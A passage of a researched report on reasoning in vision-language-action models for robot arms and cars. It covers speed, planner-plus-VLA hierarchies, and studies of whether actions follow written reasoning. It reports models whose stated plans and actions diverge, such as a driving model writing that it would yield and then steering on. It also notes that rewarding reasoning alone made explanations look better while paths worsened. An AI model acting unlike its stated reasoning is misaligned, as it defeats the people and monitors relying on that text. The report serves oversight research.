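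LaST0 produced 15.4 steps a second on an RTX 4090 with its slow part running once every four steps, compared with 13.8 for π0.5 and 1.1 for CoT-VLA, which reasons before every action. CoT-VLA predicts future images, so the fourteenfold difference doesn't measure how much faster LaST0 is than a model that reasons in text. LaST0 also uses compact vectors and updates them less often, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

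Liu and colleagues tested how old the reasoning can get before the success rate falls. Across ten simulated tasks, the success rate was between 75% and 79% when the slow part ran at every step, every second step or every fourth step, and 74% when it ran at every eighth. When they trained one model on a mix of these rates and ran the slow part at every fourth step, the success rate rose to 82%. A version with no latent reasoning scored 68%.

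Reasoning that is a few steps old can still be useful, especially if the model was trained with old reasoning. Fast ECoT reuses old text, but its model was trained only with up-to-date text. Training such a model with text of different ages might make its delayed reasoning more reliable, and people could still read the text.

LaST0 gains speed by reasoning in vectors that nobody can read, which makes it harder to oversee. Fast-ThinkAct, another latent-reasoning system that Lu and colleagues list, aims for a compromise. Its title refers to "verbalizable" latent plans, meaning plans that the system can put into words. Generating those words before every movement would bring back some of the delay. If the system generates them only on request, an overseer can get an explanation when something looks wrong but can't check the plans routinely. Someone would also have to test whether the words accurately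 describe how the vectors affect the movement.

### Generating the same text faster

If people want to check the reasoning text, faster decoding is the least disruptive way to reduce the delay, because the model still writes all of the text from the current images before the robot moves. In Duan and colleagues' tests, lower numerical precision more than halved the time per step, with no clear loss of success on the real arm.

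DeepThinkVLA instead generates actions faster, by outputting a whole chunk of them at once. Lu and colleagues report that this narrows the time gap, with a model that reasons taking 1.4 times as long as one that doesn't.

That ratio is hard to apply to other models without the underlying times. The policies in the TacitVLA study also generate the whole action chunk together, yet text-first reasoning makes them 3.4 times slower on LIBERO. On Press Button, where the text is a single subtask, they are only 1.4 times slower. Once a model generates movements quickly, the time added by reasoning first depends largely on the length of the text. Shortening the text is therefore an obvious fix, and the Li Auto team's results with shorter, more relevant labels suggest that it need not hurt performance.

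### Labels and training

Developers have to add reasoning text to their robot recordings before training. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* says this data may be difficult or expensive to obtain, but doesn't give a price. Other AI models usually do the labelling. This took a week for Zawalski and colleagues. Duan and colleagues used one model to describe the scenes and another to write the reasoning.

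The amount of labelling depends on the reasoning text the model is trained to write. RoboMME comes with subtask labels, so Lu and colleagues could train on its 400 counting demonstrations without writing any. For LIBERO, they reused the DeepThinkVLA team's descriptions of individual frames, which covered 1,616 of their 1,817 demonstrations. Their driving policies learned from 3.8 million labelled events in a proprietary collection. Labels as short as "pick up the plate" take less work to produce and check than a new description of every frame, but they also give the model less to learn from.

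Reasoning text also increases the computation needed for training, because it makes the sequences longer. In the TacitVLA comparison, the policy with no reasoning used the least computation per training update. The masked policy used slightly less than the text-first policy, because its action expert didn't process the text.

The training recipes in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* also differ in the computing and data they need. Reasoning dropout needs the same resources as full reasoning. Reasoning pre-training takes more updates because it has two stages, but each example needs less memory. It also doesn't require reasoning and actions for the same recordings, so a developer could in principle use reasoning data from other robots.

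Training on reasoning text without writing it at deployment still requires the labels and the extra training once, but it avoids the delay on every call. Latent reasoning can avoid the labelling too. Liu and colleagues get LaST0's training targets by running existing encoders on later moments in the same recordings, so no person or model has to write labels.

### The robot's own computer

The timings above come from data-centre, desktop and workstation GPUs, not from computers inside robots. A mobile robot has limited space, battery power and cooling, so its computer will usually be slower. The main problem is the time this computer needs to generate each token, rather than the space needed to store the model. On LIBERO, the text-first policy has 2.57 billion parameters, less than 2% more than the 2.53 billion in the policies that write no text.

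A slower computer lengthens T_action and T_reason but leaves the execution window unchanged. If every stage took four times as long as on the H100, the RoboMME policy would need 508 ms without text and 880 ms with text first, so generating text would make it miss the 800 ms window. On LIBERO, a computer 1.7 times slower would miss the 250 ms window even without text.

A weaker computer wouldn't slow every stage equally. The embodied chain-of-thought model ran two to four times faster with compiled 8-bit code on the H100 than uncompiled on the desktop GPU, while models without reasoning gained little from compiling. Models that write text first therefore seem to depend more on good hardware and optimised software, so a weaker computer could widen the speed gap between them and models without reasoning.

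A robot can also send its images to a larger computer elsewhere. The network adds delay to every call, and the robot needs a way to act safely if the connection drops. Computing the movements on board and doing only the slower reasoning remotely would reduce that risk, but the robot would sometimes have to act on an old subtask.

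## Does a separate planning model do better?

In the largest study so far, adding a planner to a VLA raised success by 30 to 42 percentage points on long tasks and indirectly worded instructions. On short tasks, a basic planner added nothing and an elaborate one added about 9 points. Part of the gain comes from resources added with the planner, such as web search or notes from earlier attempts. It's less clear that the planner has to be a second network, and studies comparing one network with two have had conflicting results.

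### The control loop

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe most planner systems with a single loop:

1. The cameras take images, and the system may add a text description of the scene.
2. The planner takes in the user's instruction, the images and any stored history, and writes a subtask such as "put the banana in the bowl".
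3. The VLA outputs movements for that subtask, one chunk after another, until a stopping rule fires.
4. The planner receives new images and writes the next subtask. If the robot dropped the banana, this may be the same subtask again.

The stopping rule can be a fixed timer, a success detector (a model that judges whether the robot has finished the subtask), or the planner's own estimate of how long the subtask will take.

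In the earlier notation, the planner supplies p(r | o, l) and the VLA supplies p(a | o, r), where r is now the subtask. π0.5 uses the same split, but here a separate network generates r, and r stays fixed for many VLA calls while o keeps changing. A person or program checking the robot would have one short command to approve every few seconds.

### Long tasks gain the most

Hu and colleagues tested this loop on a simulated ALOHA robot with three kinds of task. Short tasks involve moving one object. Long tasks combine two or three such moves, as in "Put the banana in the bowl and the mug on the plate". Reasoning tasks identify the object indirectly, as in "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". There were five tasks of each kind, with 200 trials per task and two minutes per trial. The same VLA controlled the robot in all three systems:

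| System | Short (%) | Long (%) | Reasoning (%) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 69.6 | 25.3 | 50.9 | 3 of 15 |
| Naive hierarchy | 69.6 | 40.6 | 66.5 | 9 of 15 |
| Best hierarchy | 78.2 | 67.1 | 80.9 | 12 of 15 |

In the naive hierarchy, the planner answers without reasoning first, receives only the raw images, keeps no memory and runs on a fixed timer. The best hierarchy combines a planner that reasons before answering with a text description of the scene, a success detector and notes from earlier episodes. The simulated scores have standard errors of 0.9 to 1.4 points, so the gaps on long tasks and reasoning tasks are too large to be due to chance.

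A rough calculation suggests that, without a planner, the VLA struggles with the long instruction as well as the movements. Four of the long tasks take two moves and one takes three. If the VLA performed each move as reliably as it performs a short task, it would complete about 46% of the long tasks, but it completed only 25%. The naive hierarchy completed 41%, close to the rate expected from its short-task score. The best hierarchy exceeded its expected rate of 59%, perhaps because it was better at detecting a failed move and trying again.

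The best simulated system had help that a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't get. It used the simulator's record of which objects were touching to describe the scene and judge success. It also had notes from ten earlier episodes of the same task, while the VLA alone had no equivalent practice. The naive hierarchy had neither advantage and still gained about 15 points on long and reasoning tasks, which is a better estimate of what a planner adds by itself.

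A real ALOHA robot had to put fruit on plates of the same colour. In this test, the best hierarchy used bounding boxes from the camera images, and its success detector received no simulator data. Results from five trials with three fruits each suggest that it beat the VLA alone, but it led the naive hierarchy by only three fruits.

The ranking also held with other models. The team combined Qwen3-VL planners with π0.5 and ran 150 trials on each of three LIBERO tasks whose instructions identified two objects by description, such as "the drink you would pour over cereal". The VLA alone succeeded in 43.3% of trials, the naive hierarchy in 70.0% and the best hierarchy in 83.8%.

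### What makes a good planner and a good VLA

Thinking helped the planner in every comparison. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest planner in the main study, thinking raised success from 48.7% to 58.2% on long tasks and from 58.5% to 75.2% on reasoning tasks. With the larger Flash model, success rose less, from 47.0% to 52.4% on long tasks and from 71.8% to 72.6% on reasoning tasks.

The planner's size made little difference. With thinking on, Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro, the largest of the three, scored within 6 points of one another on every kind of task, and Pro did worst on short tasks. In the LIBERO tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen planner scored 76.0% and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 73.3%.

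Differences of a few points in this study deserve some caution. The paper reports a long-task score of 52.4% for its standard system in most comparisons but 58.2% in the memory comparison, although the set-up should be identical. The second score and its standard error match those for Flash-Lite to two decimals, so one of the two results may be a copying error.

Describing the scene in words helped only when the description contained more than the planner would write unprompted. With images alone, the system completed 38.8% of long tasks. Adding a plain description lowered this to 35.7%, a description based on bounding boxes raised it to 47.9%, and one that included the simulator's contact data raised it to 52.4%. Zawalski and colleagues got a similar result with plans that didn't locate anything in the image.

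The choice of VLA mattered more than the size of the planner. A VLA with 3 billion parameters completed 52.4% of long tasks, and one with 1 billion completed 41.3%. When Hu and colleagues gave the smaller VLA extra training on demonstrations from the test simulator, its score fell to 7.5%. They think the extra training made it worse at following instructions, so even a slight rewording by the planner could make it fail. They got a similar result by training π0.5 on a single instruction, which cut success in the LIBERO tests from 73.3% to 32.0%.

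This finding is awkward for developers, because fine-tuning a VLA on the customer's own tasks is an obvious way to prepare it for deployment. The finding also fits the earlier π0.5 experiment, in which GPT-4 and even a human expert chose worse subtasks for the robot than π0.5 did. As a remedy, *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) proposes training the VLA on many styles of command from the start.

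### When should the planner look again?

If too much time passes between planner calls, the robot wastes time on a subtask it has already finished or can't finish. In the simulated ALOHA tests, long intervals caused multi-step tasks to run out of time. Short intervals generally did better but needed more calls, so Hu and colleagues recommend 4 to 8 seconds.

*Critic in the Loop* (2026) argues that switching at a fixed frequency makes robots rigid and severely limits their performance. The ALOHA results suggest a smaller drop in performance. An 8-second timer gave 52.4% on long tasks and 72.6% on reasoning tasks, compared with 57.4% and 80.9% for a success detector with access to the simulator's data. Letting the planner predict how long each subtask would take gave the worst result on long tasks, 43.5%.

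To simulate the mistakes a real success detector makes, the team corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of the detector's judgements. At 10%, performance didn't suffer. At higher rates, wrongly reporting success did the most damage, because the planner moved on to the next step before the last one was finished. Wrongly reporting failure did less harm, but the test may understate that harm because it made each error independent of the last. A real detector that fails to detect that the cup is on the plate will probably make the same mistake a moment later.

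The study assumed that latency doesn't matter, and it used only scenes in which nothing moves unless the robot moves it. If the robot had to wait two seconds each time the planner thinks, the task would take 25% longer with an 8-second interval and 50% longer with a 4-second interval.

Delay affects success detectors too. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* tested several models on recordings of real robots, asking for five judgements a second and counting the time each model took to answer. Slow answers quickly became irrelevant as the scene changed. Developers can make planners faster, though. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) starts from a system based on π0.5 whose planner needed 57 passes through the VLM to write a plan of waypoints. Its new planner needs at most 8, which cut planning time by a factor of 8.7 on a real two-armed robot.

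### Planners compared with a VLA that thinks

When the VLA in the ALOHA study worked alone, it received the user's instruction directly. A fairer test of a planner is to compare it with a VLA that writes its own subtasks. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports this comparison on eight long tasks with real ALOHA and Franka arms. The thinking VLA alone reached progress scores of up to 44%. With a separate planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, added to the VLA, scores were often near 80%.

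The tasks favoured the planner. Three, such as packing the ingredients for a mushroom risotto, called for a web search, which the planner could do. Two required the robot to remember how a scene had looked and restore or rearrange it. The scoring was also generous to robots that did very little. On the risotto task, a quarter of the points were for avoiding unrelated actions, so a robot that stood still could apparently score 25%.

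The team also points out that the VLA is a smaller model optimised mainly for movement. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of adding a larger, better-informed model. That model might be just as useful as part of a single network if it could run fast enough. Using two networks avoids the speed problem because the large one has to run only once per subtask while the small one keeps the arm moving.

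The team tried a second planner with the same VLA, the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash, and sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a subtask too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA failed to complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for almost three quarters of the improvement. The VLA's own failures also fell from 13% to 9%, perhaps because the better planner's instructions were easier to follow. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts behind these percentages, so the smaller differences may be noise. With the better planner, bad plans and bad movements were equally common, and improving the planner alone could remove less than half of the remaining failures.

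The choice of planner mattered much more here than in the ALOHA study, where Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro performed about equally. This may be because those three differ mainly in size and general ability, whereas Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 has extra training in planning robot tasks and judging their progress. The tasks here were also harder, and one had nine steps, while the ALOHA tasks had at most three. Hu and colleagues expect larger planners to matter more for unfamiliar problems, such as operating a new coffee machine.

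### One network or two?

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) removes the difference in size by building the planner and the VLA from the same 3-billion-parameter VLM. The planner writes a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks, so when a user says "that's not trash", it can command the VLA to put the bowl back.

Robot recordings contain few remarks like that, so the team used a larger VLM to generate them. Given a scene and a labelled step such as "pick up the KitKat", the VLM generated a request that could have led to the step, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" The team then tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task and an evaluator who didn't know which system was running.

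The planner and VLA together did better than a single VLA trained on the same invented requests. When the user asked for only the yellowish things, the single VLA often went back to clearing everything. GPT-4o, a much larger model without the robot training, also did worse as the planner and once told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle". When a human expert gave the commands, the VLA carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of the failures came from choosing the wrong step.

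This is good evidence that choosing the next step in words helps, but not that a second network does, because the single VLA never wrote out a step. Shi and colleagues say that using separate models is "not fundamental" to their design and suggest merging them. π0.5, a later model from the same company, uses one model for both planning and acting.

A more direct test comes from Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-OS*, who built all their designs from the same small backbone, with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained each on LIBERO-Long, the suite of long sequences, and tried plans made of language, image positions, a predicted future image, or a mixture:

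| Design | Success with language plans (%) | Success with its best type of plan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No planning | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| One network, plans used only in training | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| One network, plan written before acting | 60.5 | 67.5 |
| Two networks | 63.5 | 74.2 |

With language plans, both designs that planned before acting did worse than no planning. The two-network design did 3 points better than the single network that planned first, but separating planning from acting may not be the reason. In the single network, the part that generated movements received only internal representations from the backbone and the planning module. In the two-network design, that part also received the images and the instruction, which it could have used to compensate for a wrong plan.

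Gao and colleagues then compared one-network and two-network designs on five more benchmarks and found them "largely comparable". On real cloth and rope, for example, one network scored 35.4% and two scored 33.6%, against 28.5% without planning. The single network in this comparison seems to be the version that used plans only in training, since its LIBERO-Long score is the same 73.3%. If so, adding a second network that planned before acting worked about as well as training a single network with plans it didn't produce when acting, which is similar to the TacitVLA result.

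The two studies also disagree about where robots fail. The *Hi Robot* tests with a human expert showed that planning is harder than movement. Gao and colleagues conclude the opposite for LIBERO, but their figures for language plans don't support this. The planner gave the right subtask 81% of the time, and the robot completed 84% of subtasks when given the right plan.

*OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai et al., 2025) makes the strongest case for using one network. Its model chooses when to reason. On three long tasks (cooking tomato and egg, preparing hotpot and mixing cocktails), it beat a VLA without reasoning by 30% and a two-model system by 24%. On the tomato-and-egg task, it took about as long as the VLA without reasoning, while the two-model system lost time by reasoning constantly.

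Lin, Nai and colleagues argue that a separate planner lacks information about what the VLA can do and often responds too late. Both problems are real, but developers can reduce them without merging the networks. For instance, giving the ALOHA planner notes from earlier episodes about which commands its VLA handled well raised success on long tasks from 52.4% to 60.0%. None of these studies compares one network with two at the scale of the Gemini models, with the same data and the same control over when to reason.

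### Familiar tasks and new ones

Language plans from a second network lowered scores by 2.5 points in the *VLA-OS* tests, while the best planner in the ALOHA study added 42 points on long tasks. The planners differ greatly in ability, but the training data probably matters too. The *VLA-OS* models were trained on 50 complete demonstrations of each long task in the test. The ALOHA tasks were much longer than the recordings used to train its VLA, which covered the individual moves but not the full sequence.

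*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same VLA with and without a separate planner, on familiar and altered tasks. The planner is a coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. It calls the VLA, a version of π0.5, for grasping and other contact with objects, and uses scripted commands to move the arm between objects. On the standard LIBERO tasks, the VLA alone succeeded 95.3% of the time and the full system with Claude Code 96.0%. On LIBERO-Pro, which changes the instruction or swaps the positions of objects, the VLA alone fell to 50.0%, while the full system reached 82.4%.

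The scripted movements and the agent's memory both contributed to this gain. The agent had already solved one version of each task and saved the steps. When Claude Code ran the goal suite without that memory, it succeeded 79% of the time with changed instructions, compared with 87% with memory and 45% for the VLA alone. With swapped objects, it succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 42% for the VLA. So the agent could interpret a new instruction without earlier practice, but it needed that practice to handle a new layout.

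As in the ALOHA study, reasoning improved the planner. Codex succeeded on 78.5% of LIBERO-Pro attempts with its reasoning set to high and 62.5% with it off. Planning was slow in both cases, averaging 529 seconds with reasoning and 344 without.

For simple tasks with a fixed order of steps, Zhang and colleagues avoid that wait by recording a successful run and replaying its steps, updating the positions from the current images. This succeeded 72.6% of the time without any planning during the task. The figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the best recording for each task on the same scenes they used for testing. A recorded procedure also lets a person read every step before the robot starts, which a live planner doesn't.

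## Do the robot's actions follow its written reasoning?

Written reasoning influences some models' movements but rarely determines them fully. False text made one driving model choose the wrong direction most of the time, yet hardly affected the accuracy of its paths. With one robot-arm model, correct text turned many would-be failures into successes in one study but made no measurable difference in another. Developers can train a model to act consistently with its written reasoning, but a driving model trained this way still planned a path that didn't fit its stated manoeuvre about one time in six.

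### What a check needs from the text

Suppose a robot writes "pick up the knife" while a child is at the table. A person or program monitoring the text can halt the robot or replace the sentence with "wait". Halting works if the sentence correctly predicts the robot's movement, but replacing the sentence works only if the movement depends on what is written. Neither response helps if the robot writes "pick up the plate" and reaches for the knife.

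A model's written reasoning can predict its movement without causing it. If the model chooses a movement from the images and separately writes a sensible sentence about them, the two will usually match because both fit the scene. They are more likely to differ in unusual scenes, where a check matters most.

A robot's actions may not depend on its written reasoning, even when the reasoning comes first, because the network can learn to choose the same action regardless of the text. Researchers test this by changing the text while keeping the images and instruction fixed, then measuring whether the action changes.

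### False text in a driving model

Lin and colleagues ran this test on the text-first version of Li Auto's model. For the navigation task, they gave the model the usual images but always replaced its reasoning with the same passage, which described a right-turn exit sign and concluded that the car should turn right. In a second test, they kept the model's own description of each scene and reversed only the direction words, changing "turn left" to "turn right".

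They did the same with the path task, where the fixed passage described a silver SUV on the right and included an instruction to steer towards it.

| Reasoning text | Navigation F1 | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14 | 1.83 m |
| Its own, with directions reversed | 16.80 | 1.88 m |
| Fixed and mismatched | 11.84 | 2.00 m |

On navigation, the model mostly followed the text even when the signs in view contradicted it. The second test changed the direction words themselves, so it doesn't rule out simple copying of those words, although Lin and colleagues argue that it does. The model's text normally ends by stating the decision, right before the answer, so copying would explain both results. A better test would change the description of the signs and leave the stated decision alone. If the answer stayed the same, correcting the analysis would not change the answer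 unless someone also corrected the decision.

The model has to work out more of a path from the image, because the text may give a direction such as "right-front" but doesn't give the positions of the path's five points. Lin and colleagues similarly suggest that choosing a direction depends on interpreting the scene, while drawing a path depends on fine spatial detail. Their probability measurements fit this explanation. When they replaced the text with meaningless padding, the log-probability of the correct answer fell by 1.81 for navigation and 0.09 for paths. The text therefore made the correct direction about six times as probable as it was with padding, but the correct path only about 1.1 times as probable.

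The scores do exaggerate the contrast. Some path texts contain no direction words, so the reversal left them unchanged. Path error also can't worsen as sharply as F1 can, because a car approaching a target ahead drives mostly forward whether it steers left or right. In one of the paper's examples, the path extends 11.7 metres ahead and drifts 1.5 metres to the right. Its mirror image would be about 1.5 metres away on average. If that example is typical, a model that always followed reversed directions would have added roughly half a metre to its average error. The actual increase was 5 cm, so the model probably ignored many of the false directions.

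How much a model's actions depend on its text also varies with training. Lin and colleagues' hybrid model had learned both output orders. When it wrote its text first, replacing that text with padding lowered the log-probability of the correct direction by only 0.31. Two models with the same starting point and the same output order thus depended on their text to very different degrees. Developers can't infer dependence from output order, so they have to test each trained model.

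### Correcting a robot arm's text

Zawalski and colleagues tested whether people could help a robot by correcting its reasoning. On three of their hardest tasks, including picking up an unfamiliar object, the model succeeded 32% of the time by itself. A person could then interrupt once per attempt with a remark like "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to match the remark, and the robot continued, keeping the corrected text fixed for five steps. With these corrections, the success rate rose to 80%.

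OpenVLA and the larger RT-2-X, which write no reasoning, improved less when given the same kind of help through a rewritten instruction. This is good evidence that people can steer a robot through its reasoning text. But the person supplied information that the model lacked, so the result doesn't show how closely the movements follow the text the rest of the time. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could write one plan and carry out another, although they often found that its written plans and actions were strongly correlated.

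Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, measured both repair and damage. They used DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm model from Yin and colleagues, which writes new text before each chunk of ten steps. The tasks came from LIBERO-Goal, where all ten take place in the same scene, so the images alone don't show which task the robot should do. A program swapped the names of objects, turning "turn on the stove" into "turn on the cream cheese box". The team applied the swap to the instruction, the reasoning text or both, with 600 attempts for each combination:

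| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3 |
| Correct | Wrong | 76.5 |
| Wrong | Correct | 59.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.5 |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, so the robot's movements clearly depended on the reasoning. They also depended on the instruction, since success was still 38 points lower than when both were correct. Before running the test, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. Part of the gap may come from giving the model two conflicting texts.

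Most of the names in the swapping program referred to objects that weren't in the scene, so the robot often had no wrong object to pick up. Wrong reasoning might lower success more when it names an object within the robot's reach. In the other three LIBERO suites, where the robot can infer more about the task from the scene, wrong reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

Other models may follow their text more strictly. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of a model called GraspVLA in which researchers paired its reasoning for one task with an instruction for another. The robot completed the task described in the reasoning in 94% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction.

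### Corrections that make no difference

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found that DeepThinkVLA's actions depended much less on its written reasoning. They gave it correct instructions and edited its reasoning in 100 simulated attempts. It succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. It also succeeded 91% of the time when they reversed the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release". With 100 attempts, the study could miss a real difference of up to about 10 points, but a robot that consistently followed its text would have failed much more often with its actions reversed.

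The edits changed the movements. The gripper command differed from the original in 19% to 27% of the edited chunks. But it differed slightly more often with gibberish than with a reversed action, so the changes depended little on what the text meant.

Karnik and colleagues also compared each stated intention to grasp or release with the movement of the gripper's fingers during the next chunk. The fingers moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time. In the remaining 76.1% of cases, they moved no more than 2 mm.

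These figures probably overstate the mismatch, because a chunk lasts only ten steps and "pick up the mug" can be accurate while the arm is still approaching and the gripper has no reason to move. Movements opposite to the text are harder to explain. When the text called for a release, the fingers closed in 23.7% of chunks and opened in 8.7%. In some of the chunks where they closed, the robot may still have been tightening its grip before placing the object.

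The team then trained a separate model, TRUST, to improve the text. TRUST estimates from the images and the unfinished text whether the completed reasoning will be correct, and when the estimate is low, it makes more promising next words more likely. With TRUST, the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's claims about what it was holding rose from 69.3% to 90.2%. Its success rate over 1,509 LIBERO-Plus attempts hardly changed, at 78.9% without TRUST and 78.3% with it.

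The two studies of DeepThinkVLA conflict less than they appear to. Karnik and colleagues kept the instruction correct, so the model could often do the task without relying on its text. When Trinh and colleagues also kept the instruction correct but made the text wrong, success fell by an average of about 8 points across the four LIBERO suites, which is close to the smallest drop that 100 attempts can detect. The text seems to matter most when it specifies something that the images and instruction leave unclear. A person may therefore be able to change which object the robot goes for by editing the text, but not correct its mistaken response to something in the images, such as an empty gripper.

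### A route around the text

The text-first models in Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving VLAs, write a short explanation linking their decision to causes on the road before an action expert plans the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert can use the backbone's representations of the images as well as the text. Information in the images can therefore affect the path without going through the written explanation.

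In tests of Alpamayo 1.5, the planned path sometimes followed the written reasoning and sometimes didn't. In an example from Karnik and colleagues, the car approaches a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's text refers to the green light for traffic going straight. When they substituted text that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the planned path slowed towards the line and its error fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), researchers inserted texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres in one scene, but the predicted path didn't change.

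Karnik and colleagues also used TRUST in 888 simulated drives. In the 300 drives where the original model had strayed furthest from the recorded path, collisions fell from 46 to 32. Generating four complete texts and using the best one took about as long as TRUST but left the number of collisions at 46. In separate tests of the text alone, TRUST raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by Claude Opus 5.

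This is some evidence that better text can make driving safer, but it is weaker than the result on the hard drives suggests. Collisions fell only from 144 to 136 over all 888 drives, and they rose by six in the 588 drives outside the hard group. The team also picked the hard drives because the original model had done badly on them, so results on those drives would probably have improved somewhat in a second run even without TRUST.

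The braking measurements don't settle whether the car's actions follow the model's written reasoning. On the difficult drives, the model wrote 6,066 statements about braking with TRUST, compared with 2,701 without it. The total reduction in speed after those statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 m/s. If the totals include every statement, the car with TRUST slowed by an average of only about 0.004 m/s after each one.

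Song and colleagues found that driving models can plan well without generating reasoning, and proposed that the text is a by-product of planning, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). But a model that can plan without text may still follow text when it has some, so the 2026 study changes the meaning of the text directly. It also removes important objects from the images to test whether the text and the path change together.

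### Training actions to match the text

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA researchers used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, its paths and the agreement between them. When they rewarded only the reasoning, the reasoning score rose, but the paths became less accurate and matched the reasoning less closely, so a developer who judged the model by its explanations would have thought it had improved.

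Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, measured how much training can improve agreement. Their driving model writes a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "yield" before it outputs a path. They trained it on US driving and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| Training | Path matches stated manoeuvre (%) | Average path error |
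|---|---|---|
| Imitating human drivers | 60.1 | 6.12 m |
| Then rewarding accurate paths | 73.6 | 4.17 m |
| Then rewarding accurate paths and consistency | 82.5 | 4.32 m |

The consistency reward improved the match between the written reasoning and the paths by about 9 points but made the paths slightly less accurate. Gemini judged whether each path matched the reasoning. In a separate sample, it agreed with the human majority on 83 of 94 judgements, so a difference of a few points could reflect Gemini's errors.

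Foutter and colleagues point out that a path that matches a model's text doesn't necessarily depend on it, because the model can produce matching text while computing its path another way. They also edited hazards such as a falling cyclist into 66 scenes. Their model's text and path both responded appropriately, and for the same reason, in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to the cyclist but then steered without slowing down, so a program that checked only the text would have approved the manoeuvre.

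### Testing movements against the plan

A developer can also compare a model's proposed movements with its text before the robot carries them out. The system in *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for each new step in a robot arm's written plan, such as "pick up the soup". The model proposes up to ten sequences of movements, and the system simulates them. The robot then carries out the first sequence whose outcome GPT-4o judges to match the written step.

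The team compared the same reasoning model with and without this check, running 50 trials per task:

| Simulated test | Success without check (%) | Success with check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89 | 97 |
| Reworded instructions | 86 | 95 |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 38 | 53 |
| New viewpoint and background | 25 | 45 |

Many failures evidently came from movements that didn't carry out the plan. In a version of the model trained on fewer tasks, the written plans for familiar tasks were always correct, and most failures came from the movements.

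The simulated tests gave the system a large advantage. It predicted outcomes by running copies of the simulator the robot was operating in, so its predictions were extremely accurate and the robot in effect had up to ten tries at each step. A real robot would need a learned model or a detailed virtual copy of its surroundings, either of which could be wrong. GPT-4o also misjudged some grasps, especially when objects blocked the view.

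Proposing and checking ten sequences took an average of 347 ms per step of movement, compared with 147 ms for one sequence. Each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds, and the robot couldn't start a sequence until one had passed the check. This would be too slow for a robot that has to react to people moving around it.

The robot rejects movements that appear to depart from its written plan, so a person who approves the plan has more control over what the robot does. But the system doesn't judge whether the plan is good, so it also makes the robot more likely to carry out a bad one, such as picking up a knife when that is unsafe.

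### What each design lets a checker stop

The order of text and movement determines which interventions are possible:

| Design | Does the action depend on the text? | Does the text exist before the movement? | What can a checker stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-first | It can, to a degree that varies by model and task | Yes | The next action chunk, if the robot waits |
| Action-first | No, for the current action | Only if the robot waits for the explanation | The chosen action if the robot waits, otherwise only what remains of it and later actions |
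| Text written during movement | Not for the current action, but later actions can depend on it as memory | No | The rest of the movement and later actions |
| Planner with VLA | Usually, because the subtask is the VLA's instruction | Yes | A whole subtask before it starts |

When a model explains an action after choosing it, the explanation may still describe the action accurately, because the model has that action in its context. The robot could wait for the explanation before moving, so that a program could read it and stop the action. But editing the explanation wouldn't change the action, so the program would have to make the model choose again.

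In Lu and colleagues' TacitVLA, correcting an entry in the written memory can affect only later movements. If the current movement is dangerous, the robot needs an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the text.

A checker can intervene most easily in the planner design. The VLA still has to follow the command, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that narrow fine-tuning can make it less reliable at doing so. An approved subtask also doesn't specify how fast the arm moves or what it passes on the way. A developer could test whether the VLA follows commands by giving it different subtasks in the same scene and measuring how often the arm does the right one.

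Making actions depend on checked text also slows the model down. On an H100, Alpamayo 1.5 took about 2.3 seconds per step with TRUST, roughly one second longer than without it. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that extra second.

An action-first model avoids the wait. Li Auto's model generates a navigation decision in three tokens and then about 130 tokens of reasoning, so stopping after the decision cuts the number of generated tokens by a factor of about 44. Lin and colleagues suggest stopping there when speed matters and generating the explanation when people need it for an audit. The car can respond sooner because its decision doesn't depend on the text, but that also means the text only describes a decision the model has already made.

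## Will developers keep readable reasoning as training scales?

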